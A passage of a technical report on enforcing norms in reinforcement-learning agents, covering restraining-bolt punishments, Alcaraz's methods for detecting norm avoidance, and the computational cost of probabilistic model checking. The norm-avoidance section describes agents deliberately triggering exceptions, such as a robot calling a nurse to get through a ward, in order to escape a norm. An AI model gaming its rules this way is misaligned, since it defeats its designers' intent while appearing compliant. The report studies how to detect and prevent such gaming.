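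The last column shows how punishment fixes this. Stalling now earns nothing extra, so any punishment above 103.14 makes obeying the best option. This technique is called a normative restraining bolt. It follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation leads to a sanction.

Punishing violations can still make an agent stall if it can't complete its task without breaking a norm, but a bonus for compliance can make it stall even when it could complete the task without breaking any.

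### Experiments with normative restraining bolts

Because each duty has its own punishment, the technique can handle the merchant's contrary-to-duty norms, which a single LTL formula could not capture. Neufeld and colleagues set the punishments at 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for not giving up the goods when bandits attack. After 5,000 training episodes, the merchant gave up its goods in the first dangerous area, which it had to cross, and then went around the second.

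This works only if the automaton resets after each violation. Otherwise it would stay in its final state and keep penalizing the merchant after the first dangerous area, so avoiding the second would bring no benefit.

A permission is a bonus that cancels a punishment. In another test, the merchant lost 100 points for taking wood but got them back if it had no wood yet, and it took wood exactly once.

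Neufeld and colleagues found these punishments by trial and error. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2025), in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, compute them from a ranking of the norms, in work that won a distinguished paper award at the AI conference IJCAI. Their program treats each norm as a separate objective and works in three steps:

1. Compute the values of all policies that are optimal for some choice of punishments.
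2. Among these, select the policy that is best under the ranking.
3. Use a linear program to find the smallest punishments that make this policy score higher than all the others.

Suppose the delivery robot earns 1 point per delivery and N1 is the only norm. "Short" scores 0.95 minus the punishment and "long" scores 0.875, so any punishment above 0.075 keeps the robot out of the ward.

In the main experiment, the merchant's most important norm was to reach the market before sunset, and the next most important was a ban on entering dangerous areas. Every route to the market went through at least one such area. With only the ban in force, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended. With both norms, it crossed the first dangerous area and avoided the second, although the route through the second offered more resources.

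The computed punishments were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area, even though meeting the deadline was the more important norm. This is possible because a punishment only has to outweigh what the agent would gain from the violation. A merchant that reaches the market also earns points for its goods, so it presumably needs little extra incentive to arrive on time. The numbers therefore don't measure how serious each violation is, and they might be wrong for another map.

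Because each norm has its own Q-values, the designer can switch norms on and off without retraining the agent. In one test, a permission to take wood came into force only after 15 steps, and the merchant left the first tree alone but took wood from the second. Changing the norms may require solving the linear program again, but it doesn't require repeating the slower first stage.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for the computed punishments respects the ranking. The guarantee covers the *discounted* number of violations, so with a discount factor below 1, delaying an important violation by one step can take priority over everything ranked below it. Training may not find an optimal policy, so the designer still has to check the one it produces.

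Computing the punishments for the main experiment, with a merchant on a small grid, took about two and a half hours. Neufeld and colleagues (2026) therefore search for good punishments by testing samples, and train neural networks instead of storing a table of Q-values. They also relax the strict ranking, so that a large improvement on a lower-ranked norm can justify a slight deterioration on a higher-ranked one. They report better overall performance in Pac-Man with this approach. Sampling can handle larger problems, but it no longer guarantees that the punishments enforce the ranking.

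### Exceptions triggered on purpose

An agent can also escape punishment without obeying a norm by bringing about a situation in which an exception to the norm applies. Alcaraz, Neufeld and colleagues (2025) call this norm avoidance in *Norm Avoidance and Reinforcement Learning*, and Alcaraz discusses it at length in his thesis. In one of his examples, some people reportedly adopted dogs during the Covid-19 lockdowns so that they could go outside for walks.

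Suppose we use the version of N1 that allows escorted visits, G (r → escort), and the delivery robot has an action "call" that always brings a nurse. The robot can then call a nurse, go through the ward and deliver with probability 0.95. This policy never violates the formula, so a model checker will not flag it. The hospital may be happy with this, but if the exception was meant for emergencies, the robot is wasting the nurses' time to raise its success rate from 0.875 to 0.95.

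To detect such behaviour, Alcaraz separates three things that a single punishment combines. A norm is *defeated* when an exception applies. An action is *non-compliant* if it does what the norm forbids, whether or not the norm is defeated. A *violation* is a non-compliant action taken when the norm is not defeated. An escorted visit to the ward is therefore non-compliant but not a violation.

The agent learns separate Q-values for reward, goals, compliance, defeat and violations. For the last three, a step scores −1 if the event occurs and 0 otherwise, and the agent passes back the lowest value on the path instead of the sum. A defeated norm usually stays defeated for many steps, so summing would make longer paths look worse even if the agent did nothing to cause the defeat.

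These values also provide a test of responsibility. The agent is responsible for defeating a norm if it chose an action with a lower defeat value than some other available action. For the delivery robot, "call" has a defeat value of −1 and "long" has 0, so a robot that calls a nurse is responsible. If a nurse is already waiting in s, the norm is defeated whatever the robot does, so the robot is not responsible.

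Alcaraz proposes three methods, each of which ranks the values strictly:

- **Lex** first minimises violations, then non-compliance with norms that the agent itself defeated, and finally maximises reward.
- **Lex-C** adds two steps before reward. It tries to reach as many goals as possible and then chooses the most compliant way to do so. This makes it look for an alternative compliant path even if somebody else defeated the norm.
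- **Lex-O** ranks the values like Lex-C, but excuses an agent that defeated the norm while lawfully pursuing another of its goals.

Under Lex, the delivery robot would take the corridor instead of calling a nurse to get through the ward.

### The six test cases

Alcaraz compared the methods with a policy that only maximises reward, using six small examples:

| Case | Situation | Correct behaviour | Methods that get it right |
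|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An obstacle blocks the road, which allows a car to use the pavement. There is no other route. | Use the pavement | All, including reward only |
| 2 | The same, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 3 | A household may buy energy from the national grid only if it has used less than the optimal amount from a shared pool. It could use less on purpose, then buy and store cheap energy. | Use the optimal amount and buy nothing | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
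| 4 | The same, but the household uses less in order to share with its neighbours, which is a second goal | Share, then buy | Lex-O |
| 5 | A tram may speed only if it is late. It could wait for more passengers and then speed. | Leave on time | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |
| 6 | The same at a busy stop, where waiting serves a second goal | Wait, but keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | Lex, Lex-C, Lex-O |

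Maximising reward gives the correct behaviour in one of the six cases, Lex in four, Lex-C in five and Lex-O in all six. The reward-maximising policy violates the norm outright in cases 3, 4 and 6, and uses an unnecessary exception in cases 2 and 5.

The correct choice is partly a matter of opinion. In case 4, Lex and Lex-C make the household share its energy but not buy any afterwards. Alcaraz thinks it should do both, but notes that readers who disagree can use Lex-C. Lex-O also depends on which goals the designer lists. If "spend time with nurses" were a goal of the delivery robot, calling a nurse could count as a legitimate reason for the escort.

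The formal definition of norm avoidance doesn't fit these verdicts as it is written. It applies to a non-compliant step under a defeated norm if "at least one" of two conditions is not met:

1. External causes defeated the norm, and no alternative path to a goal complies with it.
2. The agent defeated the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no alternative compliant path leaves the norm undefeated.

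In case 1, the first condition is met because the obstacle defeated the norm and there is no other route. The second is not met because the car did not defeat the norm while pursuing another goal. Under the definition, using the pavement is therefore norm avoidance, although Alcaraz counts it as correct. A single step will hardly ever meet both conditions, because one excuses the agent when something else defeated the norm and the other when the agent defeated it.

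The definition works if we change "at least one condition is not met" to "neither condition is met". Using the pavement is then acceptable in case 1 but not in case 2, where the longer route is available. Buying energy is avoidance in case 3 but not in case 4. In cases 5 and 6, speeding is avoidance because the tram could have left on time and kept to the limit. For case 6, this holds only if "alternative path" in the second condition means a path to the next stop, not to the second goal of serving more passengers.

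All six examples are deterministic and have at most nine states, so the agent can learn their values almost exactly. In a larger environment with random outcomes, Q-values are only estimates, and a tiny error can change the decision under a strict ranking. If the estimated defeat values of two actions are −0.300 and −0.301, the agent counts as responsible for choosing the second, even if the true values are equal. Alcaraz suggests tolerating small differences, but this also means accepting a small risk of real violations.

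A designer who needs a guarantee can write the distinction into the norm. If the norm automaton records whether the robot called the nurse, the formula can excuse only escorts that the robot did not request. With this change, the model checker computes a maximum probability of lawful delivery of 0.875, instead of 0.95, when no nurse comes unasked.

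## How the cost of checking grows with the state space

The time a check takes depends on the number of states, which depends on how many variables describe the robot's surroundings and how many norms need memory. For example, recording whether the robot called a nurse takes a small automaton. This adds almost no checking time in a model with five positions, but in a realistic model each such automaton can double or triple a state space that is already large.

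### Time per round and number of rounds

Linear programming finds the best probability of reaching a goal in time polynomial in the size of the listed model. *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) proves that related problems with rewards, such as maximising the average reward per step, are P-complete, which puts them among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Using many processors therefore probably can't make solving them dramatically faster, although it can if no action has a random outcome. Reachability is a special case of maximising average reward. If the robot earns 1 point per step once it is in g and nothing before, its expected long-run average equals its probability of reaching g.

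Each round of value iteration computes an average for every action in every state. With |S| states and |A| actions, a round takes O(|A| · |S|²) steps if every action can lead to every state. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* notes that a round is faster when most transitions are impossible, which is the usual case. For a model with 35,200 states, five actions per state and three possible outcomes per action, the formula gives about 6.2 billion steps. A program that stores only the possible transitions needs 528,000 steps.

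The number of rounds depends on how long the agent can, by chance, go without reaching a final state. Interval iteration took about 85,000 rounds for the agent that stays put with probability 0.9999. With probability 0.99999 it takes about 850,000, although the model file is only one digit longer. Adding states can have the same effect. An agent that must succeed at 20 steps in a row, each with probability 0.5, and starts again after every failure needs about 2.1 million steps on average. Value iteration therefore takes millions of rounds, and each further step in the chain doubles the number.

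The number of rounds also depends on the deadline. Value iteration needs five rounds to check whether the robot can arrive within five steps, and a million rounds for a deadline of a million steps, even though that deadline takes only seven digits to write down. *On the Complexity of Value Iteration* (Balaji, Kiefer and colleagues, 2018) proves that deciding whether a given action is the best first move for a given deadline is EXPTIME-complete for rewards and EXPTIME-hard for reachability. Every algorithm for either problem therefore takes exponential time on some inputs.

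The violation costs in the previous section use discounting, which makes the number of rounds easier to bound. According to *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems* (1995), value iteration takes polynomial time for a fixed discount factor γ, but on some models the number of rounds is proportional to 1/(1 − γ) · log(1/(1 − γ)). Raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 makes this expression 15 times as large.

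Even with a fixed discount factor, no formula based only on the number of states and actions can bound the rounds value iteration needs to find the best policy. *The Value Iteration Algorithm is Not Strongly Polynomial for Discounted Dynamic Programming* (2013) constructs small models in which this takes more than e^m / (−ln γ) rounds, where m is the total number of actions. For ten actions and γ = 0.9, this is over 200,000 rounds. The best action in these models is barely better than the next best, so a designer who accepts a slightly worse policy can stop much earlier.

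Policy iteration has a similar worst case. Melekopoglou and Condon show in *On the Complexity of the Policy Improvement Algorithm for Markov Decision Processes* that four variants of it can take exponential time.

### From variables to states

Designers rarely list states by hand. They describe a model by variables and by how each action changes them, and a program generates the states. Suppose the hospital model gives the robot 100 positions and 11 battery levels, and has five doors that can each be open or closed. It then has 100 · 11 · 2⁵ = 35,200 states. A further door adds a few lines to the model file and doubles the number of states:

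| Doors | States | Memory for one value per state |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35,200 | 0.3 MB |
| 10 | 1,126,400 | 9 MB |
| 15 | 36,044,800 | 288 MB |
| 20 | 1,153,433,600 | 9.2 GB |

This growth is the state explosion. An algorithm that is polynomial in the number of states is still exponential in the number of doors.

Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (1998), in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, distinguish flat models, which list every state, from compact ones, which describe states using variables. Their sand castle example has two yes-or-no variables, whether there is a moat and whether there is a castle. Building the castle succeeds with probability 1/2 if there is a moat and 1/4 if there is not. A compact model stores probabilities like these in a small decision tree for each action and variable. A flat model stores a matrix for each action, with a row and a column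 for every state. With 20 yes-or-no variables, each matrix has over a trillion entries.

For compact models, deciding whether some policy reaches the goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete, an earlier result that Littman and colleagues restate. Every algorithm for the problem therefore needs exponential time on some compact models. If the agent must finish within a polynomial number of steps, the problem is PSPACE-complete, so it probably still has no polynomial-time algorithm.

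Checking is hard partly because a good policy may be too large to write down. Littman and colleagues therefore also study plans of limited size. The simplest is a sequence of actions fixed in advance, whatever happens along the way. Deciding whether such a sequence succeeds often enough is PP-complete, and PP contains every problem in NP. A short policy, such as a small neural network, is therefore not necessarily easy to check. In the collision task described earlier, even the Markov chain for a single trained policy had a million states.

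### What norms add

A simple ban on entering certain states does not enlarge the state space, because a program can delete those states or make them final. If the hospital banned the robot from fifty rooms, for example, the model would become smaller.

Norms that need memory multiply the number of states. The automaton for N3, the duty to report before arriving, has three states. With ten such norms, the product MDP can have up to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 copies of each original state. For the model with five doors, that is about 2.1 billion states, and storing one eight-byte value per state takes 16.6 GB. Value iteration needs twice that memory if it keeps the old and new values in separate lists. Interval iteration also needs an upper value for each state. It must remove end components too, and Hartmanns and Kaminski point out that the memory needed for this worsens the state explosion.

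The transitions take far more memory than the values. With five actions per state, three outcomes per action and 16 bytes for each outcome, the product needs about 500 GB.

If all ten norms are absolute, most of these states are unnecessary. A run that violates one norm has already failed, so the program can merge all product states that contain a violation into a single failure state. Each norm then has only two statuses, "clear" and "owing", and the product has at most 35,200 · 2¹⁰ states plus the failure state, or about 36 million. Ten such norms therefore add up to as many states as ten more doors would. The program can't merge the violation states this way if the designer wants to rank violations, because the model must then record which norms the robot has broken.

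The product may also be smaller than these figures because the robot can't reach every combination. For N3 alone, it reached only 8 of 15. But if ten duties can be outstanding independently, all 1,024 combinations of "clear" and "owing" can occur.

A duty with a deadline usually needs a larger automaton, because the automaton has to count the remaining steps. If the robot must reach a nurse within 60 steps of a call, the automaton needs about 60 states.

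Kasenberg and Scheutz's method also multiplies the actions, because it lets the agent keep or suspend each norm at every step. With ten norms, each action has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions. If the product has 2.1 billion states with five ordinary actions each, the program has to consider more than ten trillion choices in every round. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest heuristics that pick out the norms likely to matter, but leave them to future work.

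A single complicated norm can require just as much computation. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis proved in 1995 that checking an LTL formula on an MDP can take time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, though only polynomial in the number of listed states. Andriushchenko, Bork and colleagues (2024) report in *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* that about ten years earlier, PRISM's methods translated one fairness requirement into an automaton with 4 states. Two such requirements joined by "and" produced an automaton with over ten thousand states, and the translation of three did not finish within a week.

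Newer translation programs have largely removed this obstacle for formulas of practical size, according to Andriushchenko and colleagues. The worst case remains, but most of the norms in this report have automata with two or three states. A hospital with many simple rules is therefore more likely to have trouble when many small automata are multiplied together.

### What current tools can handle

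Andriushchenko and colleagues report on the 2023 edition of QComp, a friendly competition between tools that analyse probabilistic models. One test measured only how well the programs generate the states. On a computer with 128 GB of memory and a limit of 30 minutes, at least one program could generate the states for 204 of 229 standard problems. Storm's main engine did so for 202 of these. The experimental parallel engine of the tool Momba was on average 9.1 times as fast as its sequential version, so extra processors help with generating states, whatever the theoretical limits on solving the equations.

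Memory grew in proportion to the number of states, but the amount per state varied greatly. Momba's original engine uses at least 16 bytes for every variable. The hospital model with ten norms has 17 variables, so its 2.1 billion states would take at least 565 GB, not counting transitions. Storm packs variables into as few bits as they need, so each state takes 36 bits and the full list takes about 9.4 GB.

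A second test measured how long the tools took to compute the best long-run average reward on a laptop processor with 8 GB of memory. Storm used value iteration, MultiGain linear programming, and PET a form of value iteration that tries to avoid most of the states. These are four of the larger models, with times in seconds:

| Model | States | Storm | MultiGain | PET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consensus | 104,576 | 4.83 | 189.95 | 4,505.29 |
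| mer (4) | 119,305 | 41.82 | 2,385.99 | 41.52 |
| eajs (1000) | 193,728 | 0.71 | 36.61 | 345.28 |
| wlan | 284,446 | 1.26 | 9.04 | 24.82 |

The number of states predicts checking time poorly. Storm took 33 times as long on "mer" as on "wlan", even though "wlan" has more than twice as many states.

The number of states is a poor guide to memory use, because models differ in how many transitions each state has. In the tests in *COOL-MC*, the full collision task was too large for a laptop. It had only 1.08 million states, but about 110 transitions per state. On a larger 11 × 11 grid, the laptop could handle the Markov chain of a trained policy, which had 1.8 million states but only 52 million transitions, or about 29 per state. Building this chain took 65 minutes, and checking it took five.

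A tool's settings can also affect how fast it checks a model. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* (2020) summarises QComp 2019, in which the tools ran first with default settings and then with settings chosen for each problem. Storm was the fastest tool on a third of its supported problems with the default settings and on half with the chosen ones.

Checking a model with up to a few hundred thousand states is therefore usually routine, even on a laptop. Brázdil and colleagues write that linear programming often performs worse than other methods above a few thousand states, and that value iteration runs out of time or memory above a few million. The hospital model with 35,200 states is easy to check. With ten absolute norms, it has 36 million states and needs a large computer or one of the methods below. The full product has 2.1 billion states, too many for a program that lists them all.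 More memory raises these limits, but doubling it only makes room to add one more door to the model.

### Decision diagrams

A decision diagram stores the model or its values as a graph instead of a list. To look up a state, the program reads one variable at a time and follows the matching branch until it reaches a number. If two branches continue identically, the diagram stores the shared part only once, and it skips variables that don't affect the result.

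Suppose that, from some position, the robot can reach the goal only if all five doors are open, and that its chance of success is then the same at every battery level. A list needs 11 · 32 = 352 entries for this position, one for each combination of battery level and door states. The diagram needs five decisions, one per door, because any closed door makes the chance of success zero and the battery level doesn't affect it.

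The saving depends on regularity. If every state has a slightly different value, no two branches continue identically and the diagram becomes larger than the list. The order of the variables matters too. Suppose a model has ten pairs of doors and the program checks whether the two doors in each pair match. If it reads each pair together, it only has to store whether there has been a mismatch after each pair. If it reads the first door of every pair before the second doors, it has to store which of 1,024 combinations it has seen.

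QComp 2023 compared both kinds of storage on stochastic games, which are like MDPs except that an opponent makes some of the choices. Each run had one processor core, 8 GB of memory and ten minutes. The table gives times in seconds for plain value iteration:

| Game | States | PRISM-games, list | PRISM-games, diagrams | Tempest, list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe_nav | 17,052,941 | over time | 110.8 | over time |
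| investors | 14,569,251 | out of memory | 62.8 | 171.2 |
| hallway_human | 2,025,000 | 50.1 | 4.0 | 101.3 |
| avoid | 1,436,404 | over time | 240.8 | 12.9 |
| ManyMec | 75,002 | over time | over time | 98.6 |

Diagrams handled the two largest games well but failed on one with only 75,002 states. They can also fail while a program is still generating the model. One of Storm's engines, which builds a diagram and then converts it to a list, ran out of memory on four of the 204 problems.

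### Merging equivalent states

Two states are equivalent if they have the same labels and offer the same choices. Two choices count as the same if they lead to each group of equivalent states with the same probability. A program can merge equivalent states into one without changing any probability the designer might want to compute.

Suppose the robot's chance of getting through the hospital depends only on how many of the five doors are open, not on which ones. The model then needs six cases for the doors instead of 32, and it shrinks from 35,200 states to 6,600. If a norm concerns one particular door, the program has to track that door separately. There are two cases for that door and five for the number of open doors among the other four, so the model has ten combinations and 11,000 states.

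Small differences can prevent exact merging. If one door jams with probability 0.021 and the others with 0.02, that door is no longer interchangeable with the others. The usual merging algorithms also start from the full list of states, so although they speed up the computation, they don't help if the list doesn't fit into memory. In that case, the designer has to recognise the symmetry and write the smaller model from the start.

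### Exploring only the states that matter

Some states are so unlikely that they hardly affect the result. Brázdil and colleagues use this to check a model without building all of it. Every state starts with a lower value of 0 and an upper value of 1, and the program repeats four steps:

1. Simulate a run from the start, guided by the current values, and create new states as the run reaches them.
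2. Update the lower and upper values of the states on this run.
3. Look for end components among the states found so far, and collapse them.
4. Stop if the two values of the start state are close enough.

Suppose that in the small delivery example, "go" in the corridor leads to a breakdown with probability 0.099 instead of 0.1, and to a basement with a million states with probability 0.001. Without exploring the basement, the program must consider both extremes, that the robot never delivers from there and that it always does. The highest probability of arriving under N1 is then between 0.7 / 0.8 = 0.875 and 0.701 / 0.8 = 0.87625. So some policy meets the requirement of 0.85 and none meets 0.9, whatever the basement contains.

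This method may be unable to show compliance with an absolute norm. If the basement might contain a forbidden laboratory, the unexplored part leaves a violation probability of up to 0.001 / 0.8 = 0.00125 under "long". This bound shows compliance with a limit of one violation in 500 runs, but not with a ban. To prove that a policy never enters the laboratory, the program has to search every state that the policy can reach, however unlikely.

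Křetínský and Meggendorfer, who also worked on the method of Brázdil and colleagues, generalised the idea to what they call a core, a set of states that the agent has at most a tiny probability of leaving under any policy. A program that has found a core can use it to check several properties.

PET implements these ideas. In the table of average rewards above, it was about as fast as Storm on "mer", where it needed to explore only a very small part of the model, but it took over 900 times as long on "consensus". Simulating runs and maintaining two sets of values takes time, and PET can't make up for that by skipping states if most of them affect the result.

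### Abstraction

A program can also merge states that are only similar, which leaves some uncertainty in the result. If the robot model distinguishes three ranges of battery charge instead of 11 levels, the number of states falls from 35,200 to 9,600. Each merged state then stands for several charges, which may have different chances of success. The program computes the best probability of arriving under two assumptions, first that the robot always has the most favourable charge in the range and then that it always has the least favourable. The true value lies between the two results.

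If the required probability lies outside the interval between the two computed bounds, the check is complete. If the bounds are 0.82 and 0.91 and the requirement is 0.85, the program has to split a range and repeat the computation. In an unfavourable model, this continues until the program has restored most of the original states, and the computation in the earlier rounds is wasted.

SeQuaiA, a tool in QComp 2023, uses abstraction to gain speed at the expense of precision. It analyses chemical reactions, where a state records the number of molecules of each substance and there can be infinitely many states. By replacing exact numbers with ranges and combining sequences of reactions, it analyses standard complex examples in a fraction of a second. But it computes only the order of magnitude of a probability, which is often enough for biologists but not for a designer who has to distinguish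 0.875 from 0.9.

### Checking the parts separately

Compositional methods analyse parts of a model separately and combine the results. If a hospital has ten identical floors connected by a lift, a program can analyse one floor and reuse the result for the others.

But the best policy on one floor may depend on the other floors. Suppose a floor has two exits, and raising a robot's chance of reaching the east exit lowers its chance of reaching the west one. Which exit the robot should prefer depends on what lies beyond them. The result for the floor therefore has to contain the whole trade-off between the exits, like the Pareto curves described earlier, and with many exits, computing that trade-off can take more work than the program saves.

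Norms are easier to check separately when the policy is fixed. A policy keeps ten absolute norms with probability 1 exactly when it keeps each of them with probability 1. The program can therefore get an exact result by building ten products with at most 105,600 states each and checking the goal on the original model, instead of building one product with up to 2.1 billion states. If the norms allow a few violations, the sum of the ten violation probabilities is an upper bound on the probability of breaking at least one norm. Subtracting this sum from the probability of reaching the goal gives a lower bound on the probability of reaching it without breaking any norm.

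Checking each norm separately works only if the policy doesn't itself keep track of all ten norms, since otherwise its chain already contains their combinations. It also fails when the designer wants to know whether *any* suitable policy exists, because it misses conflicts that arise only when norms apply together, such as the one between N1 and N2.

### Activating only the relevant norms

Most norms apply only in certain places or situations. Krishnamoorthy, Luo and colleagues use this to avoid the full product in *A Computational Framework for Integrating Task Planning and Norm Aware Reasoning for Social Robots*. Their program first builds an MDP for the task alone. Then, for every set of norms that can be active in the same state, it adds the penalties for violating those norms and computes a policy in advance. As the robot moves, the program looks up which norms are active and follows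 the corresponding policy.

If at most two of 20 norms are ever active together, the program needs no more than 211 models: one without norms, 20 with one norm and 190 with two. In the experiments, the time to compute the full model, which covers all the norms, grew exponentially with the number of norms, and a machine with 128 GB of memory could not compute it for more than 20 norms. With a limit on how many norms interact, the time grew only polynomially. If all the norms can be active at once, the method still has to build the full model.

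The robot also has to recognise which norms are active. *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems* (Krishnamoorthy, 2019), a longer account of the project, uses a decision tree for this. In one example, the robot first checks whether the hallway is on fire. If it is, the robot checks whether its owner is there and, if so, whether the owner is walking towards the flames. The robot checks the most informative facts first, so it doesn't have to compare its situation with every stored scenario. If it can't observe a fact, it can use the norms listed at the last node it reached.

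Leaving norms out of the model reduces computation, but the agent cannot plan for the norms it leaves out. In a traffic simulation, a car drove towards a road that it was not allowed to enter in that direction, because its model did not include the norm for that road. It then had to turn back and take another road. In random test problems, policies from the reduced models earned slightly less reward than those from the full model, and Krishnamoorthy and colleagues suspect that such loops were part of the reason.

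A robot can even get stuck in a loop if the policy for one set of norms sends it from one state to another and the policy for the next set sends it back. When the program detects this, it switches to a model that contains the norms of both states. That ends the loop, but it can't undo a move that has already led to a dead end. Suppose a robot takes a one-way lift to a floor where a norm forbids using the only exit. If the norm becomes active only on that floor, the program adds it to the model after the robot can no longer go back.

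The method therefore reduces the computation needed to find a policy but doesn't prove that the robot can reach its goal while complying with the norms. To prove that, a designer can treat the combined rule for choosing actions as one fixed policy and check the Markov chain it induces, one norm at a time if the norms are absolute.

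## Checking with an uncertain model and while the agent runs

Someone has to estimate the probability that a hospital corridor is clear, usually from records of earlier trips. The robot's best value under N1 is 0.875 if "go" leads from the corridor to g with probability exactly 0.7. Suppose the hospital knows only that this probability lies between 0.65 and 0.75.

### Intervals and the worst case

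An interval MDP stores a range for each transition instead of a single number. It is a kind of robust MDP, a model in which each action has a whole set of possible distributions over next states. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* describes the analysis as a game. The agent picks an action, and an opponent called nature then picks the distribution from the set that is worst for the agent. This adds a minimum to the Bellman equation:

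V(x) = maxₐ min_p Σ_y p(y) · V(y)

Here p ranges over all distributions that fit the intervals for action a in state x. To find the worst distribution, a program first assigns each next state the lower limit of its interval. It then assigns the remaining probability to the next states in order of increasing value, raising each to its upper limit before moving on.

If the robot in the corridor still returns to s with probability 0.2 but breaks down with a probability between 0.05 and 0.15, the lower limits are 0.65 for g, 0.2 for s and 0.05 for b. These limits leave 0.1 to assign. In the worst case, it goes to b, which has value 0, so the equation is V = 0.65 + 0.2V and the value is 0.65 / 0.8 = 0.8125. In the best case, it goes to g, and the value is 0.75 / 0.8 = 0.9375.

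| Requirement | Worst case, 0.8125 | Estimate, 0.875 | Best case, 0.9375 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | fails | passes | passes |
| 0.9 | fails | fails | passes |

The intervals don't show whether the robot meets either requirement. It meets the 0.85 requirement only if the corridor leads to g with probability at least 0.68, and the 0.9 requirement only if that probability is at least 0.72. Both thresholds are within 0.02 of the estimated probability.

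The graph checks ignore the size of the probabilities, so they can still give a single result. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives every possible transition an interval with a lower limit above 0, so all models that fit the intervals have the same dead ends.

The worst-case update also assumes that the distribution for each state and action can vary separately from the others, a property known as rectangularity. If the unknown probabilities depend on one another, the result can be too pessimistic. Suppose the robot's route needs a fire door to be open at one point and closed at a later one, and the door is open with the same unknown probability x, between 0.4 and 0.6, independently each time. The chance of getting through is x(1 − x), which is at least 0.24. Taking the worst case for each probability separately gives 0.4 · 0.4 =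 0.16. This is still a valid lower bound, but a designer might reject a good policy because of it.

### How many trips an interval needs

The formula used earlier for simulating a fixed policy also applies to a single transition. With 95% confidence, an interval of ±0.05 around the observed share takes 738 trips through the corridor. If the observed share is 0.7, an interval from 0.68 to 0.72 would be just narrow enough to settle both requirements, and it takes 4,612 trips. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead uses Clopper–Pearson intervals, which need less than half as many trips for the ±0.05 interval.

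These numbers are for one unknown probability. In a larger model, all the intervals have to be right at once, so the designer must divide the permitted chance of error among them. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for models built from a fixed set of records. The hospital model with 35,200 states has 528,000 transitions. Dividing an error probability of 0.05 equally among them raises the number of samples the formula requires per action from 738 to 3,374, or about 594 million samples for all 176,000 combinations of state and action.

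*Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested an interval method by Schnitzer and colleagues (2025) on two sizes of a grid navigation task and found that its guarantees were much more conservative on the larger grid. Guarantees derived directly from whole runs stayed about as close to the measured safety on the larger grid as on the smaller one. But whole runs can be used to evaluate only the policies that produced them, while an interval MDP can also be used to look for a better policy.

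Many programs repeatedly collect samples, compute intervals and solve the interval MDP until the result is precise enough. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes*, point out that most published versions of this procedure are unsound. A 95% interval is valid for a number of samples fixed in advance. If the hospital recomputes it after every trip, one of the intervals will eventually miss the true probability, and the hospital may stop at that one if it stops as soon as it likes the result.

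A simple repair gives each new computation a smaller share of the permitted error, but this makes the intervals wide. Kueffner and colleagues instead use confidence sequences, series of intervals that are all correct at once with the stated probability, however long sampling continues. They also estimate the average value of an action's next states directly, without first estimating each transition. Their program needed on average 50 times fewer samples than the previous best method.

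### Transitions that nobody has seen

These methods assume that the designer knows which transitions are possible. In *Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs*, Akshay, Bansal and Mahla (2026) drop this assumption and study whether samples can show that a given policy reaches its goal with probability 1.

Suppose a jammed door holds the robot in the corridor at each step with probability 1 − ε and otherwise lets it through to g. The robot is certain to arrive eventually if ε is above 0, and never arrives if ε is 0. Until somebody sees it get through, the records fit both cases. The probability of seeing nothing in N attempts is (1 − ε)^N, so keeping it at or below δ requires

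N ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

For δ = 0.05, this is 299 attempts if ε is 0.01, 29,956 if ε is 0.0001, and about three million if ε is 0.000001, even though the model has the same few states each time. Akshay and colleagues conclude that no number of samples computed only from the model's size and the desired confidence is enough for every model.

The result also covers checking a proof that someone else supplies. Such a proof assigns each state a number that falls on average by at least a fixed amount per step until the agent reaches the goal. For the repaired corridor, where "go" leads to g with probability 0.8 and back to s with 0.2, the policy "long" has a proof that assigns 2.5 to s, 1.5 to l and 0 to g. These are the expected numbers of steps to the goal, and they fall by exactly 1 per step on average.

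The designer can get a guarantee by knowing a lower limit p_min on every nonzero transition probability. If p_min = 0.001, for example, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence that the robot can't slip from the corridor into the ward after 2,995 trips without such a slip. Akshay and colleagues then learn an approximate model, compute the expected number of steps on it, and prove that these numbers are also valid for the true model if the approximation is close enough. This condition is conservative, and in their experiments the numbers were often still valid when it failed. This can happen because the numbers can tolerate a large error in the model. The robot's numbers still fall on average as long as the corridor sends it back with a probability below 0.6, three times the estimate.

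The limit p_min has to come from knowledge of the building or the machine, because the samples can't supply it. Even with such a limit, a method can be impractical. Brázdil and colleagues prove that an algorithm can use samples, without storing the transition probabilities, to bound the best probability of reaching a goal. But according to Kueffner and colleagues, the algorithm needs an astronomical number of samples even on toy examples.

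### Uncertainty about which norms apply

A newly delivered robot may also not know the hospital's rules. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, Ninell Oldenburg and Tan Zhi-Xuan (2024) have each agent assign a probability to every norm that might be in force. For each norm it would violate, the agent subtracts from its reward the penalty for the violation times the probability that the norm exists.

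Suppose a delivery is worth 1 point, violating N1 subtracts 0.5, and the robot assigns probability 0.3 to N1 being in force. "Short" is then worth 0.95 − 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.8 and "long" 0.875, so the robot takes the corridor. It would go through the ward if that probability were below 0.15.

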